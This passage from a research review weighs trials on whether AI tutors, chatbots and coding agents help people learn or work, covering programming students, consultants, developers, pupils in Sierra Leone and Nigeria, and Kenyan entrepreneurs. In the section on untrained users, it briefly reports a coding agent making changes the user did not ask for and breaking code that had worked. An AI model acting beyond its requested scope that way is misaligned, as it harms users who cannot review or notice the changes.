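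Other researchers found no loss in learning. In the Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, 275 students worked with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor that gave hints but no full solutions, or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither learned more about the concepts or understood code better than the group without AI. An earlier experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (cited by Bergh and Vassar and by Chen and colleagues) gave 33 of 69 novices OpenAI's Codex, a model that writes code. Those 33 did better on the exercises, and the two groups did not differ significantly in what they retained, either on a test straight afterwards or on one a week later.

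*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies with 1,069 learners, from middle school to university. Students who had learned with AI scored 0.76 SD higher on exams that allowed it, but 0.06 SD lower on exams that didn't, with a plausible range from 0.36 SD lower to 0.24 SD higher. Only the second result measures unassisted skill. The estimate is close to zero, but the range is wide enough to include a moderate harm or a useful gain.

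Only four of the ten studies were true experiments, and only three lasted more than ten weeks. The literature search ended in December 2025, before the trials by Shen and Tamkin, Bergh and Vassar, and Gardella and colleagues came out. In a course, unlike a one-hour session, lectures and other homework may make up for exercises that the AI did. No study has compared beginners with a modern assistant, with an agent and with neither over a whole course. Chung and colleagues' Python course lasted five months, but every pupil had the AI tutor.

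### Coding agents

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because an agent leaves the user even less to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something close to this with 54 computer science students. The students had 50 minutes to build a web page with a tic-tac-toe variant on a 25-square board, and did not know that a test would follow. One group had an agent that changed their code directly and let them accept or reject each edit. The other had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the program themselves.

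Students with the agent built a more accurate page in less time, but then scored more than 0.80 SD below the chatbot group on twelve questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a line changed. A language model wrote different questions for each student to fit their program. The researchers reviewed all the questions and found no major problems.

The agent also hid differences in skill. Among students using the chatbot, those who had scored higher on a web programming quiz beforehand built better pages, but with the agent nearly everyone's page was good. In both groups the higher scorers understood their code better, so a teacher who marked only the pages made with the agent would not have seen who understood their code.

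In the last part, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their page with only the limited chatbot. The former agent users did slightly better. Balepur and colleagues argue that this was only because the agent users started from better code, since their advantage reversed after an adjustment for the quality of the first page. That adjustment is unreliable because the agent had improved the first page, so people who wrote an equally good page without an agent were probably better programmers to begin with. The safer conclusion is that agent users could extend their programs about as well as the others despite understanding them less, at least for small additions and with some help.

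Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for those who accepted changes without looking, but even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored no higher than the 25 who pasted in the task requirements. The comparison is blurred because many students did both, but it doesn't support the idea that asking for explanations is enough. When students are grouped by what they put in their requests, those who used programming terms scored highest, at 74 percent.

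The study measured how well students understood one program, so it doesn't show whether they became better at programming. An expert can program well and still barely remember a script she had an agent write yesterday. For beginners, understanding the program and learning to program are harder to separate, because the program is an exercise meant to teach them. Students rated their own understanding lower when they used the agent but still preferred using it. One asked what the point of learning was if the AI could build the page.

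In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and Haque, 2025), 15 graduate students added features, with and without Copilot, to a large program that other people had written. Here too, completing the task was not a reliable sign that a student understood the code.

### Making learners explain the code

In most of these trials, people chose how to use the AI, but *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) assigned one way of using it. The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of short coding courses who could write a simple function in JavaScript. They had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses, using React, a toolkit none of them had used professionally.

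One group worked without AI. A second group had an assistant in the code editor that could insert its code with one click. A third group had the same assistant but had to explain in their own words how the code worked before each large insertion. Another language model evaluated each explanation and, if it was too shallow, gave guiding questions until the learner improved it. Learners needed 2.4 attempts on average.

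Afterwards, the researcher switched off the AI and introduced a bug into each program. The bug made a selected course appear on the screen before the database had confirmed it, so the course could vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug alone.

| 26 people in each group | Score of the application | Building time | Repaired it without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
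| No AI | 65% | 88 min | 69% |
| AI, no conditions | 92% | 48 min | 23% |
| AI, had to explain the code first | 89% | 65 min | 62% |

The comparison between the two AI groups is the most informative because both used the same assistant for the same task and built about equally good applications. Requiring people to explain the code added 16 minutes and raised the number who could repair the program from 6 to 16. The six who could repair it without this requirement had asked the assistant for explanations about four times each, while those who failed had almost never asked.

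But the explanation requirement also gave a strong hint about the test. Its standard question asked how the code handled "state updates", meaning how the program keeps its data and the screen in sync, and the researcher later broke this part of the code. Most of those in the third group who succeeded said they knew where to look only because of the requirement. A test on a different kind of fault might have shown a smaller benefit. The repair task also came immediately, and the people who worked without AI had finished much less of the application, so their repair task was not quite the same. The trial shows that a short explanation can prevent much of the damage to a learner's understanding of the part she explained, but people who had to explain their code did not do better than those who worked without AI.

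Making people run and debug code may help as well. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a trial in which 54 people learned with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot set up as a teacher, or a teaching system with a workspace for writing, running and repairing code. Neither teaching version could give complete solutions. People with the workspace improved most, whether they started below or above the median. Each condition had only 17 to 19 people, so the groups split by starting level were very small, and no group learned without AI.

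*How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?* (Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant designed to make users think before accepting its help. Participants needed fewer attempts to debug their programs in a final test than on earlier problems, though practice on those problems could also explain the improvement.

Instructors could also teach students to use an ordinary assistant better. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned all 1,024 students in a first-year programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to one of four conditions. Brief instruction led students to write prompts aimed more at learning. But only 431 students completed every stage, and they may have been unusually conscientious. Better prompts also may not lead to better programming. Franco and colleagues' written guidance changed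 how students used a chatbot but not their exam scores.

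## What untrained people can produce with AI

Many people want a program without wanting to learn programming. A shop owner might need one that works out which stock to reorder, or a nurse might want one that helps plan shifts. Coding agents can now build such programs for them. The evidence is less clear on whether these users also learn a skill in the process.

### A session with a coding agent

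Suppose an accountant who has never written code wants to match a month of bank payments to invoices. She gives a coding agent the two files and explains her rules in ordinary English. One payment may cover several invoices, small bank charges don't matter, and she wants a list of everything left unmatched. The agent looks through the files, writes a program and runs it. The program fails because some dates are written with the day first, so the agent corrects it and runs it again. She notices that the list shows a refund as a missing payment and tells the agent, which changes the program without her ever looking at the code.

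People usually decide what to build and the coding agent decides how, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The study covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, for each message from the user.

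Agents sometimes do more than the user asked. One of the computer science students in the trial by Balepur and colleagues complained that the agent made changes in unexpected places and broke parts that had worked. These students had been coding for more than five years on average, so they had some chance of noticing such changes, whereas the accountant would notice a fault only if it showed up in her list.

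### Who succeeds with Claude Code

Anthropic had its model Claude read each transcript and judge whether the user had achieved their goal. A "verified success" also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or the user's own confirmation. In sessions that produced code, software workers reached verified success 34 percent of the time and people in other occupations 29 percent. They reached at least partial success 89 and 88 percent of the time, respectively. Managers did slightly better than software workers on verified success, though Anthropic suspects that managers may just be more likely to say so when they get what they wanted.

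Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Expertise here means knowing the problem, which is often different from knowing how to code. The accountant would rate highly because she knows the matching rules and caught the refund. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would rate as a beginner.

| Outcome of the session | Novices | Intermediates to experts |
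|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and separate software workers from everyone else. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the problem seems to be nearly as useful as mastery. Novices abandoned 19 percent of sessions that hit trouble, such as an error or a failed test, without any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Experts who hit trouble were usually attempting more valuable tasks, so they and the novices were probably stuck on different kinds of problem.

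The study's weakness is that Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the two ratings may not be independent. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to check, and one sign of success was a passed test. A user who asks for tests is likely to get a higher expertise rating and leave better evidence of success, even if her program is no better than others. A session that goes smoothly may also make its user look more competent. The gap persists on the looser standard, which requires no hard evidence, but Claude also rated success on that standard.

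Anthropic checked some of the ratings against automatic records, which showed that code had changed in more than 90 percent of the sessions Claude had labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports Claude's account of what people were doing, but it doesn't test the expertise ratings. Anthropic also doesn't know whether anyone used the finished programs. A user who can't read code may confirm that a program works when it contains a fault she can't see.

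The 5-point difference between occupations is also weaker evidence about untrained people than it looks. Users chose Claude Code themselves, so the lawyers and teachers among them were probably more technical than most of their colleagues. Some people outside software are also experienced programmers, such as a physicist who has written code for ten years. Claude inferred occupations from the transcripts and could do so in only about 70 percent of sessions. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people in every occupation believe they can use it.

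In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, reported in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 81 percent had tried AI in their research, but only 20 percent used a coding agent more than once a week. Researchers with typically male names used agents at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names, and the difference remained within the same discipline and career stage. Agent users had also posted about 75 percent more working papers over six months than comparable colleagues, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. Agent users may have been more productive to begin with, or agents may help more with starting a project than with finishing one.

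### Consultants doing a data scientist's work

A randomized trial avoids self-selection. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports one run at Boston Consulting Group in spring 2024 with consultants whose jobs did not involve data science. More than 60 percent had never coded or knew only the basics. Each consultant was randomly assigned two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The tasks were cleaning up data with Python, answering questions about statistical models, and predicting the results of football matches. A randomly chosen half had ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and some training in using it. The others were trained to use Google and the websites that programmers usually consult.

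The researchers compared both groups of consultants with 44 of the firm's data scientists, who did the tasks without AI. ChatGPT reduced the consultants' shortfall from 63 points to 14 in coding, from 32 to 12 in statistics and from 43 to 26 in prediction. Because the researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own, the consultants must have contributed something.

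People who had never coded gained most from ChatGPT on the coding and statistics tasks. Those who already called themselves competent coders got the best results, finishing only 5 points behind the data scientists on both tasks. Prior skill still mattered, but much less than it did without AI. The benchmark slightly overstates how well participants would do against data scientists today, who would have AI too.

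Using ChatGPT also made the consultants worse at judging what it could do. After the tasks, the researchers asked everyone how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of a set of problems. For the four it could not solve, the consultants who had used ChatGPT rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those who had not. This matters most for people without training, who have few other ways to tell when an answer is wrong.

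Only 487 of the 986 consultants assigned to a group finished both tasks. Slightly more consultants dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, but the results held up when the researchers accounted for this. Several researchers worked for the consulting firm, one worked for OpenAI, and Wiles was a paid consultant to the firm during the experiment. Today's coding agents are much more capable than the GPT-4 of 2024 and would probably need less help from the consultants.

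### Where experienced programmers stand

If AI mainly supplies skills that the user lacks, experienced programmers should gain less from it than novices. Some field evidence supports this. Cruces and colleagues cite three experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 software developers, in which access to a coding assistant raised the number of tasks completed by 26 percent, with larger gains among less experienced developers. But they also cite Daniotti and colleagues, who studied more than 160,000 developers and found that the gains were concentrated among experienced developers, with little sign of benefit early in a career. Otis and colleagues likewise found that AI business advice helped only the stronger entrepreneurs in Kenya.

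Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on coding assistants and productivity. They concluded that the assistants can raise productivity, but that the evidence does not yet support simple, universal conclusions, partly because researchers measure productivity in so many ways. They counted 187 measures across the research, and a typical study used about five. Results were more often positive when developers judged their own productivity than when researchers measured it.

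Programmers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 programmers in the trial had worked for about five years, on average, on a large open-source project (software whose code anyone can read). They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

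The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew well. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and many said it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues note that their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. An untrained person's situation is closer to those cases, because she usually starts from scratch and has no faster way to do the work without AI.

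This result is now out of date as a measure of the tools. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who between them worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these estimates in February:

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
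| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore left out tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

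*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger's reanalysis of the same data (TFD, 2026), estimated an average time saving of 6 percent. The saving was 12 percent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the programmer with the largest estimated saving. The last figure is weak evidence that individuals differ, because chance would make some programmers' estimates higher than others' even if AI had helped everyone equally.

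METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, trials with fixed tasks, and trials that assign each programmer to work either always or never with AI. Meanwhile, it has turned to other kinds of evidence, including a survey of 349 technical workers conducted between February and April (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building a dashboard that nobody badly needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

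Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could get done, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. These newer estimates suggest that skilled programmers now save much more time than they did in early 2025, but they can't show whether novices gain more or less than experts because they included no novices.

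### What people can do afterwards

Wiles and colleagues call AI an "exoskeleton", which lets people lift more while they wear it but doesn't make them stronger. After the tasks, the consultants answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, on topics such as selecting rows of data in Python and handling missing values. Those who had used ChatGPT scored much higher on the tasks but did no better on these questions than those who hadn't.

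That is good evidence that higher assisted performance did not bring more learning, but weaker evidence that the consultants learned nothing. The comparison group had spent up to three hours on the same kind of task, with training and helpful websites, and may have learned something too. The researchers reported no knowledge test from before the tasks, so it is unclear whether both groups improved or neither did. Five questions are also too few to detect a small gain, and one of them asked only for the chance of getting three heads in a row. The consultants did no worse than the comparison group, whereas the programmers with an assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial learned less than those without.

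Cruces and colleagues found a modest gain. They recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 and divided them by education, with the cutoff at completing half of a university or other postsecondary course. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, then used an attached report to diagnose the problem and reply with a solution. A randomly chosen group could ask an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report. Everyone then answered questions about the case without AI. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average for less educated people without AI, calculated separately for the task and the questions.

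| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task, with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Questions afterwards, no AI during the task | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Questions afterwards, AI during the task | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

The less educated group wrote much better replies with AI than the more educated group wrote without it. Among people who used the assistant, the more educated gave it more detailed instructions on how to reason about the problem and were less likely to paste its text into their reply unchanged (60 percent did, compared with 70 percent of the less educated). Cruces and colleagues think these habits explain part of the gap that remained between the groups.

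On the follow-up questions, less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 SD higher than those who hadn't. Among more educated people, the difference was 0.071 SD, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two education groups was smaller among people who had used AI, but this too could be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that AI narrowed the gap in assisted performance, but not that it narrowed the gap in unassisted skill.

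Even the 0.171 SD gain may not be a gain in skill. It came entirely from an open question asking participants to explain the root cause of the problem to their boss. With AI, 84 percent of less educated participants had identified that cause in their reply, compared with about 50 percent without it. Some who used AI may just have remembered what the assistant had told them minutes earlier. Measuring whether they had become better at diagnosing business problems would have required giving them a new one.

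The best evidence that AI-assisted work can build lasting skill comes from a call centre. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. With the assistant, workers resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. According to the summary by Cruces and colleagues, novices and less skilled workers improved by 30 to 34 percent. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

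The AI assistant sometimes broke down, leaving workers without recommendations. These outages were close to a surprise test of unassisted skill, because workers could not choose when they happened. During outages, workers who had been using the AI were still more productive than they had been before it arrived. Workers improve with experience anyway, so the result depends on how well Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated the effect of the AI from ordinary practice. It helps that they could compare workers who already had the assistant with others still waiting for it. *Generative AI at Work* also reports that workers' English became more fluent, particularly among those based abroad.

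The call-centre workers had conditions for learning that the consultants and the Argentine participants lacked. They used the assistant day after day on recurring problems and saw how each customer reacted. They also had to read every recommendation and decide whether to follow it, so the AI gave them examples without taking over the conversation. Those who followed the recommendations more closely improved more, although they chose how closely to follow them.

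Similar AI assistants may have different effects in different workplaces. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment with customer-service workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Customer ratings rose most for workers who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest. The researchers left open whether workers would learn from the assistant in the long run or lose skills they no longer practised.

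An accountant who uses a coding agent has less opportunity to learn programming than a call-centre worker has to learn better replies, because she never needs to read the code. She may well get better at explaining what she wants and spotting wrong results. Anthropic's ratings suggest that these skills matter a good deal, but the ratings compare different users, so they can't show whether the same person improves from one session to the next.

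## Which learners gain most

Less educated adults in Argentina gained most from an AI assistant while they could use it, but the people who succeeded most often with Claude Code already understood their problem well. Results from trials of learning are also mixed. In Taipei, putting problems in a better order helped Python beginners but hardly anyone else. In Sierra Leone and Nigeria, pupils who were already ahead gained most from chatbot sessions.

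### Reasons to expect either result

In theory, weaker learners gain most from AI tutors because they have more left to learn and fewer other sources of help. For example, two pupils might both add 1/2 and 1/3 and get 2/5. One is far behind and has nobody at home who can help her. Without AI she may make the same mistake for months, so a chatbot that explains common denominators could help her a great deal. The other is usually good at maths and would have found the mistake herself the next day, so the chatbot saves her a day.

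The same example can support the opposite conclusion, that the second pupil gains more. Common denominators make sense only to someone who understands that 1/2 equals 3/6. The first pupil may not understand this, and may not know enough to say which step lost her. The second can ask why she can't just add the tops and the bottoms. She is also more likely to notice a mistake by the chatbot, because she can see that 2/5 is less than 1/2 and can't be the sum. She may also keep using the chatbot for longer. In the American reading trials, the pupils who used the AI tutor without a helper were more often high achievers.

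Both arguments can hold in the same classroom. Researchers can measure the net result, d, which is positive if stronger learners gain more and negative if weaker learners do.

### Maths lessons in Sierra Leone

The clearest estimate of d comes from a trial in 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the trial, which the company ran with Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for the pupils who are learning least. It covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in grades 7 and 8. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half the classes to spend two of their four weekly maths lessons on Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that tends to ask questions rather than give answers. The other classes had their usual lessons.

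The teacher introduced the topic and gave the pupils a prompt to type in. Pupils then worked with Gemini in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes, and swapped roles each lesson. Afterwards the class discussed what it had learned. Guiding questions appeared in 76 percent of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in only 2 percent. Classes used Gemini for about 15 hours on average over the eight-week programme, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for.

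Oxford MeasurEd, an outside firm, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher than the others, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. The effect grew by 0.195 SD for each SD of starting level, with a range from 0.07 to 0.32. In the equation that includes this extra term, the effect on an average pupil is 0.250 SD, so

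gain from Gemini = 0.250 + 0.195 × starting level

Without Gemini, final scores rose by 0.187 SD for each SD of starting level. These three numbers give the predicted scores of any pupil, here in SD relative to an average pupil without Gemini:

| Starting level | Final score without Gemini | Final score with Gemini | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD below average | −0.187 | −0.132 | 0.055 |
| Average | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
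| 1 SD above average | 0.187 | 0.632 | 0.445 |

The weaker pupil gains about 0.06 SD and the stronger one about 0.45, so the gap between them doubles from 0.374 to 0.764 SD. If the gain rises linearly with starting score, it reaches zero for a pupil about 1.3 SD below average (0.250 ÷ 0.195), and pupils who started lower would have learned less than in ordinary lessons. If starting scores follow a bell curve, at most about one pupil in ten was that far behind.

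The prediction for weaker pupils is much less certain than the table suggests. With the flattest plausible slope, a pupil 1 SD below average would gain 0.18 SD, and with the steepest she would lose about 0.07 SD. The average effect is also uncertain, and the true relationship may not be a straight line. The trial is good evidence that stronger pupils gained more, but it can't show whether the weakest gained anything. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, states that the majority of students benefited. That is a prediction from the straight line, because no trial can show how the same pupil would have done without the AI.

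Pupils with higher starting scores may have gained more partly because of a difference between grades. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 pupils scored 0.08 SD lower with Gemini than without it. Both grades took the same test, so the older pupils probably started with higher scores. If Gemini lessons worked better in grade 8, the equation would show larger gains for pupils with higher starting scores, even if strong and weak pupils in the same class gained equally. Google estimated the two patterns in separate equations, so its results don't show which one explains the other. The grade 7 result also comes from only 16 classes.

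Google suspects that motivation, digital literacy and reading hold weaker pupils back. Its data don't support reading as the cause, because pupils who read English better did not gain detectably more. Unwillingness to log in can't be the main explanation, since the sessions took place in class. Weaker pupils may also have gained less because the stronger pupil in each pair did most of the thinking. Google could not check this because pupils shared devices and the chat records could not be matched to individual scores.

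### English after school in Nigeria

A World Bank team had already found a similar pattern in another subject. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. Pupils of about 15 could volunteer, and 52 percent did. Places were assigned to volunteers at random. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, in which pairs of pupils shared a computer and talked to Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. A teacher supplied the opening prompt and then kept pupils on task.

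The pupils offered a place scored 0.31 SD higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and about 0.23 SD higher on the English part. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's regular end-of-year English exam. The exam result is the most convincing because the exam covered the whole year's work and was not written with the programme in mind.

Pupils gained at every starting level, but those with better earlier results and those from better-off homes gained more, so the programme widened the gap between strong and weak pupils. Girls started behind boys and gained more, which narrowed the gap between the sexes. In Sierra Leone, girls' estimated gain was 0.08 SD larger than boys', but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

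The World Bank's blog post on the trial, *From chalkboards to chatbots*, emphasises that the programme helped all students, not just the highest achievers. The research paper's abstract emphasises that the highest achievers gained most. Both are accurate, because weaker pupils gained but the gap between them and the highest achievers widened.

San Martin and Sajid (2025), who check research code for the World Bank, reran the analysis and reproduced every table and figure. This rules out calculation errors but doesn't show what caused the gains. Pupils who did not get a place had no extra English sessions, so the gain reflects both the chatbot and up to 18 hours of additional supervised work. Stronger pupils might have gained more from any extra lessons, with or without AI.

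### Whether better-prepared students use AI better

If stronger learners gain more because they ask better questions and catch mistakes, their conversations with the AI should show it. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, a randomized trial with 318 students from universities of widely differing rank in China. All were new to their subject: 237 studied game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions, and 81 studied Python. A randomly chosen two-thirds could use GPT-4o while they studied, did an assignment and reviewed the material. Everyone then took an exam without it. The whole session lasted about 100 minutes.

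The researchers read the chats from the assignment and classified each student by what he or she mostly did:

| Behaviour during the assignment | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not use the AI | 38 |
| Copied its answers with little thought | 75 |
| Tried the problem first and then asked | 63 |
| Checked or questioned its answers | 12 |
| Found and corrected its mistakes | 24 |

The 99 students who tried first, checked or corrected generally did better in the exam than the students without AI. Those who copied gained little or nothing. Better-prepared students were more likely to be among the 99. In the game theory course, the probability rose by 17 percentage points for each step up a three-step scale of university rank, and by 16 for each step up a similar scale of prior knowledge.

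Yi and colleagues' estimates show a smaller role for behaviour than their claim that allowing for it "substantially weakens or eliminates" the link between a student's background and exam score. Among game theory students with AI, each step up in university rank went with 1.77 more exam points, or 1.52 after allowing for behaviour. Behaviour therefore accounted for 14 percent of the advantage of a higher-ranked university, and it accounted for 19 percent of the advantage of prior knowledge. In Python, the figures were 31 and 32 percent.

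"Eliminates" refers to the Python course, where the remaining advantage was no longer statistically significant. But more than two-thirds of the estimated advantage remained, and with only 54 Python students who had the AI, a real advantage can easily fail to reach significance. However, the calculation used only two categories of behaviour, and a finer measure might have explained more of the advantage.

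The calculation also covers only students who had AI, and students from better universities would probably score higher in an exam anyway. To find out whether AI helped them more, Yi and colleagues also made a comparison with similar students who had no AI. The better prepared gained more in all four cases, by about one exam point per step in Python and by 0.13 and 0.03 points in game theory, but chance could explain all these differences.

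No one assigned the behaviours at random, either. A student who corrects the AI's mistake has to understand the problem already, so correcting may be a sign of skill more than a cause of it. The experiment by Singh and colleagues that Walker and colleagues summarise more directly tested the benefit of trying first. In it, 97 graduate students wrote hints for faulty programs, and some could see the AI's hints only after submitting their own. Those students wrote better hints but did not do significantly better in a later test than students who could ask the AI at any time or students without AI.

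#### Skill with AI instead of prior knowledge

Anand and Idan (2026) found in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* that learners' gains depended on their skill in using AI. They had 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The others could use textbooks, videos, classmates and anything else except language models. In the exam, which allowed one page of notes but no AI, the ChatGPT group earned 56 percent of the marks and the others 48 percent, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

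Students who were better at writing precise requests and at filtering and checking the answers gained more from ChatGPT. Anand and Idan call this skill "AI interaction competence". College grades and pretest scores did not predict who gained more. Beginners got more from ChatGPT than advanced students did, but only if they were good at using it.

Their measure of skill with chatbots is hard to interpret. The paper lists it among the things students rated themselves on, but later says that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. It may also partly capture knowledge of the exam topic, because people who are good at using chatbots probably know something about how chatbots work. In addition, 20 people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and 9 dropped out of the group with it, so the people who took the exam in each group may have differed in motivation.

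A non-significant result is also only weak evidence that prior knowledge made no difference. In an exploratory analysis, Anand and Idan found that among students without AI, those with low starting scores improved most, while gains in the ChatGPT group were more even. The students who knew least seemed to get no clear advantage from ChatGPT over ordinary resources. This resembles the pattern in Sierra Leone, although in this trial it could be due to chance.

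Some of the beginners with ChatGPT also got a roadmap, a list of the essential topics in a sensible order. They averaged 45 percent, compared with 38 percent for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and their scores varied less. The roadmap seemed to help those who were weakest at using AI the most. Beginners told to study for four hours a day instead of three did no better. The roadmap's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the results suggest that not knowing what to ask held some beginners back more than lack of time did.

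### Advice that the user has to judge

In a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of them a business assistant based on GPT-4. Their published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. The assistant lowered performance by nearly 10 percent for owners whose businesses had been doing poorly, but may have raised it by more than 15 percent for those who had been doing well. Differences in the quality of the owners' questions did not explain who gained.

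The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice but followed different parts of it. An assistant might suggest lower prices, a delivery service and longer opening hours. Each could help some shops, and the owner has to know which would help hers. An owner with poor judgement may do worse with a long list of plausible ideas than with none. The experiment measured the revenue and profit that owners achieved with AI, so it doesn't show whether anyone became better at business.

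Experience also mattered in a trial of patent lawyers using an AI drafting assistant, run by Autor and colleagues and cited by Contractor and Reyes in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Senior lawyers later did better on unaided work, but junior lawyers did not.

Two trials suggest that the form of AI advice given to teachers matters for the pupils of weaker teachers. According to Walker and colleagues, Sungu and colleagues gave teachers in Turkey a chatbot for planning lessons, writing tests and other work. Most used it to generate teaching materials, which they barely revised. Average exam scores did not change, but the pupils of weaker teachers did worse. Wang and colleagues gave American tutors AI suggestions, modelled on those of experts, for what to say next to a pupil. Pupils of the least experienced and lowest-rated tutors gained most. A suggested message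 takes less judgement to use than a whole worksheet, and the tutor soon sees how the pupil responds. This might explain the different results, but the trials also differed in country, subject and length, so it is a guess.

### The results side by side

The table lists these trials alongside earlier ones that reported results for different groups. All were randomized except Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions.

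| Study | People | Kind of help | Who gained more | AI during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone | Gemini in maths lessons, in pairs, with a teacher | Pupils with higher starting scores | Off |
| De Simone and colleagues | Pupils of about 15 in Nigeria | Copilot after school, in pairs, with a teacher | Stronger pupils, better-off pupils and girls | Off |
| Yi and colleagues | 318 university students in China | GPT-4o during a study session | Perhaps the better prepared | Off |
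| Anand and Idan | 179 American students | ChatGPT for self-study | People skilled at using AI | Off |
| Otis and colleagues | 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs | Business advice from GPT-4 | Owners of stronger businesses | On |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 adults | An hour with an AI tutor | Weaker students, in maths | Off |
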